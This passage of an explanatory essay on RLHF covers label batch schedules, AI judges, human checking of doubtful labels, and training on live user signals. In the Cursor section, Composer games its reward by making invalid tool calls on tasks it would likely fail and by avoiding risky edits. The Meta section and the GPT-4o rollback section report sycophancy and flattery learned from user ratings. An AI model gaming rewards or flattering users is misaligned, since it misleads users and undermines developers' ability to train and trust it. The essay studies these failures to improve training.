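| Growing | 1,000, doubling to 32,000 | 42 days | 1,000 | 10,800 |
| Overlapping | 10,500 each | 32 days | 14,700 | 14,000 |

Growing batches limit how many labels are lost to unclear instructions. If half of the labels given before the first correction are unusable, the developer loses 500 labels with growing batches, 5,250 with equal ones and 7,350 with overlapping ones. At \$5 per label, these losses come to \$2,500, \$26,250 and \$36,750, respectively.

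The growing schedule leaves about twice as many answers missing as the equal one, mostly because of its last batch. By then the developer has 31,000 labels to guide the choice of questions, so the missing answers matter less. A bigger drawback is that the last batch contains half of all the labels, all for answers from a single version of the policy, and no later round can correct problems caused by training on them. Labelers also need 15 days for that batch, so its first labels are two weeks old when the developer can use them.

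A very small first batch may not be enough to train a policy. When Banerjee and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts, 230 human-labeled examples lowered its win rate against reference summaries from 41% to 20%. The model needed about 6,000 examples to recover, which would cost \$7,800 at their estimated price. It is therefore safer to use a first batch of 1,000 to test the instructions, and perhaps the reward model, than to train the policy.

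The batches for Llama 2 also grew, but mainly because Meta hired more labelers and they became faster. The last of the 14 batches was 45 times as large as the first, an average increase of 34% from one batch to the next. The geometric schedule from bandit theory would multiply the running total of labels by 2.75 with each batch and leave 64% of them for the last, whereas Meta's last batch contained 18%. Meta's project therefore shows that growing batches are practical, but doesn't test whether the theoretical schedule is best.

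Hiring more labelers as batches grow allows each batch to still arrive within a week. A developer who buys 100,000 comparisons over six weeks could ask for 4,000 in the first week, 8,000 in the second, 16,000 in the third and 24,000 in each of the last three. The vendor would start with about a sixth of the final workforce, so idle time costs less while the instructions are still changing. Once the labels are reliable, the developer can overlap the larger batches to avoid waiting between them. Vendors assign labelers weeks ahead, so the developer has to agree to this growth before seeing the first label.

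## Faster feedback from AI judges and users

A developer who can't wait for a vendor can get faster feedback from another language model that compares the answers, or from the behavior of the product's existing users. Both can provide feedback within seconds or hours, while labelers take days or weeks. But this feedback differs from the judgments of careful labelers, and the developer needs human labels to find out where.

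### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model told to read two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. It answers in seconds, so only computing power limits the number of rounds. Google DeepMind's experiment with 3,125 rounds was practical only because a model made the choices. Lambert says that many new teams use AI feedback to avoid collecting human data, and that the balance of human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown.

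AI labels are also cheap. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per comparison, including the cost of generating the answers, compared with an estimated \$1.30 for a human-labeled one. Their AI judge compared each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and they used the majority choice as the label.

Repeated votes average out random errors and the effect of answer order, but they don't remove a bias that affects every vote, just as buying more labels from one labeler doesn't remove the effect of that labeler's habits.

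Banerjee and colleagues found that most of the benefit of AI labels came from the first few hundred dollars' worth. One model, Olmo, got worse as spending on AI labels rose from \$400 to \$1,000. Its win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Human labels kept improving the models, but even \$13,000 worth beat the best AI-labeled result only on helpfulness, and only for two of the three models. Another AI judge scored these tests, so the scores could miss errors that both judges share.

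Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, compared the verdicts of three AI judges with those of four people on 100 pairs. Where the people reached a consensus, the AI verdict matched it 77% of the time if the judges were unanimous and 58% if they were split. Disagreement among judges is therefore a useful sign that a person should check the pair, though unanimous verdicts can also be wrong. Three independent judges who were each right 60% of the time would produce almost the same figures, so the test doesn't show whether these judges shared their errors. If they did, adding more judges would help little.

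A developer can also calibrate a judge against human labels, but Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that errors which cancel out in one set of comparisons may not cancel out in another. Suppose a judge overstates the chance that people prefer a story by 10 percentage points in half of all pairs and understates it by 10 points in the other half, so its average error is zero. If active selection draws 90% of the pairs from the first half, the judge overstates the chance by 8 points on average. Du and colleagues account for the judge's likely bias when choosing pairs. On public chatbot comparisons with 17 judges, this reduced the estimated loss in policy quality by 29% compared with the same method without the adjustment.

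### Sending the doubtful comparisons to people

Instead of choosing between people and models, a developer can let a judge label everything and ask people to check the labels most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a Microsoft project, did this in several steps:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and the developer fits a reward model to its labels.
2. The developer ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
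3. Labels with strong agreement stay, and the method reverses those with strong disagreement.
4. People label a batch of the pairs just above that point in the ranking, where the reward model sees little difference or mildly disagrees.
5. The developer fits a new reward model to the human labels, each repeated several times, and the most reliable AI labels. The cycle then starts again.

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) also sends uncertain verdicts to people, then uses their answers to estimate whether the judge is right about similar comparisons. The table shows how often the labels or the reward model agreed with human preferences before and after the human checks.

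| Study and task | AI judge | Share sent to people | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, helpful and harmless answers | GPT-4o | 6% | 74.7% | 89.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, Reddit summaries | GPT-4o | 7% | 78.8% | 88.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, coding | GPT-5.4 | 3.4% | 63.9% | 67.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, coding | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% | 53.7% | 77.7% |

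The gain with GPT-5.4 is small, but people checked only about 101 of 2,949 comparisons. Correcting the errors in 101 random comparisons would have added only about 1.2 points. The much larger gain with the weaker Qwen judge varied by almost ten points between runs.

In the Microsoft experiments, the gain per human label was about 16 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs on the first task and five times as large on the second. Without any human labels, accuracy barely changed over five cycles. It also barely changed when Xu and colleagues added human labels without repeating them or leaving out doubtful AI labels. This may explain why Banerjee and colleagues, who divided a budget between human and AI labels without directing people to the judge's mistakes, gained nothing from mixing the two.

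Real labelers would probably produce smaller gains than the Microsoft figures suggest. If labelers disagreed as often as InstructGPT's did, even a perfect reward model would predict only about 84% of their individual choices, so an accuracy of 89.6% requires more consistent reference labels.

Xu and colleagues also tested how many batches to split the human labeling into. Spreading it over several cycles raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with doing it all at once, but making the batches smaller didn't clearly help further. They recommend about two batches, because each additional one adds a wait for labelers and a round of training. An AI judge can therefore speed up most of the loop, but human feedback still arrives slowly and in a few large batches.

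### What users' behavior measures

A user who picks one of two answers provides an ordinary preference label, but most user signals concern only one answer. If a model explains compound interest with a story and the user keeps chatting, the user may have enjoyed the story, or may need to ask what it meant. Even a thumbs-up doesn't show that the user would have preferred the story to an answer that gave the formula.

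For its chat characters, Meta tried to predict five signals: whether the user continued within ten minutes, reacted with a heart, gave a thumbs-up, gave a thumbs-down, or wrote feedback. Nie and colleagues kept only the predictions of continuing and thumbs-up, which were the most reliable and agreed well with the reward model based on labelers' choices. They used these to help select answers for fine-tuning, but not as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the policy could exploit their flaws.

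They describe several such flaws. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question and gave it later, for the final answer, so the predictor favored long answers over useful questions. Many thumbs-ups came at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, and this rewarded flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could do well by recognizing the topic. The predictor could also rely on the user's mood earlier in the conversation instead of the quality of the last answer.

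### Training on live use at Cursor

The code editor Cursor does use live behavior as a reward. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

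$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%.

Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect data for the next update. It keeps this interval short because its training method requires suggestions from the current model. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

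The developer decides what counts as accepting a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who takes twelve seconds to read a long suggestion and then accepts it would count as having rejected it.

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version every five hours, again to keep the data on-policy. Training on older data would increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. The signal is so noisy that each update needs a large batch, but Cursor has enough users to fill one within hours. Few labeling operations could collect such large batches so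 quickly. In a test on users, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Live training also exposed gaps in the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. Meta's thumbs-up signal had the opposite flaw of undervaluing such questions. Both developers had to look at the behavior itself to notice the problem.

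Most users react to Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Even with live training, better judgments may therefore take longer to arrive.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a partial test of whether people's quick approval matches what they value on reflection. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

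Before the release, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and most automatic tests looked good. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. It completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

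The episode shows that an answer can win approval in the moment without being what the developer, or many users, want over time. This agrees with the shopping experiment in which people rated two chatbots equally until they learned how their purchases had turned out. But it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings, since OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. Some fast feedback was useful, as user feedback was among the signals that revealed the problem within two days of the full release. The testers' doubts could have prevented the release, but OpenAI gave more weight to the quantitative results.

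### A fast signal with slow corrections

A developer can use an AI judge or user signal to guide training from hour to hour, and use batches of human labels to correct that signal. Ordinary RLHF already works this way, with the reward model as the fast signal. An AI judge or live traffic adds newer information between batches, but it can also be wrong in ways that the model will learn to exploit.

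How often corrections are needed depends mainly on how quickly training moves the policy into areas where the fast signal is wrong. As an illustration, suppose that after $t$ days of training the judge reports a gain of $t$ points, while the true gain is

$$t - 0.05t^2.$$

The true gain peaks at 5 points on day 10, when the judge reports a gain of 10, and falls to zero by day 20. If the developer keeps training while waiting three weeks for human labels, the correction arrives after the gain has disappeared. Halving either the training speed or the judge's error would move the peak to day 20. A developer with slow labelers therefore has to train more slowly or find a more accurate judge.

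The developer doesn't know this curve and has to estimate the judge's error from human labels on a random sample of the current policy's answer pairs. The sample should be random because routing sends people the comparisons that look doubtful. A judge biased toward flattery may favor it with confidence, and routing would never send those errors to a person. With 200 random pairs a week, a fall in agreement between the judge and labelers from 75% to 65% would be about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference between two weeks. At \$5 per comparison, the sample costs \$1,000 a week. A clear fall is a reason to pause training and order a full batch. A new feature or a new group of users is also a reason, because earlier agreement is weak evidence about comparisons of a different kind.

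The fast labels can also make the human sample more informative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses human choices on a random 10% of comparisons to correct AI verdicts on the rest. Suppose the AI judge prefers the new model in 66% of all comparisons, and people agree with the judge 82% of the time, whichever model it picks. The new model's estimated win rate among people is then about 60%. With 50 human labels and a very large number of AI labels, the standard error of this estimate is about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without AI labels would take about 80 human labels. At that point, only more human labels or a more accurate judge would improve the estimate.
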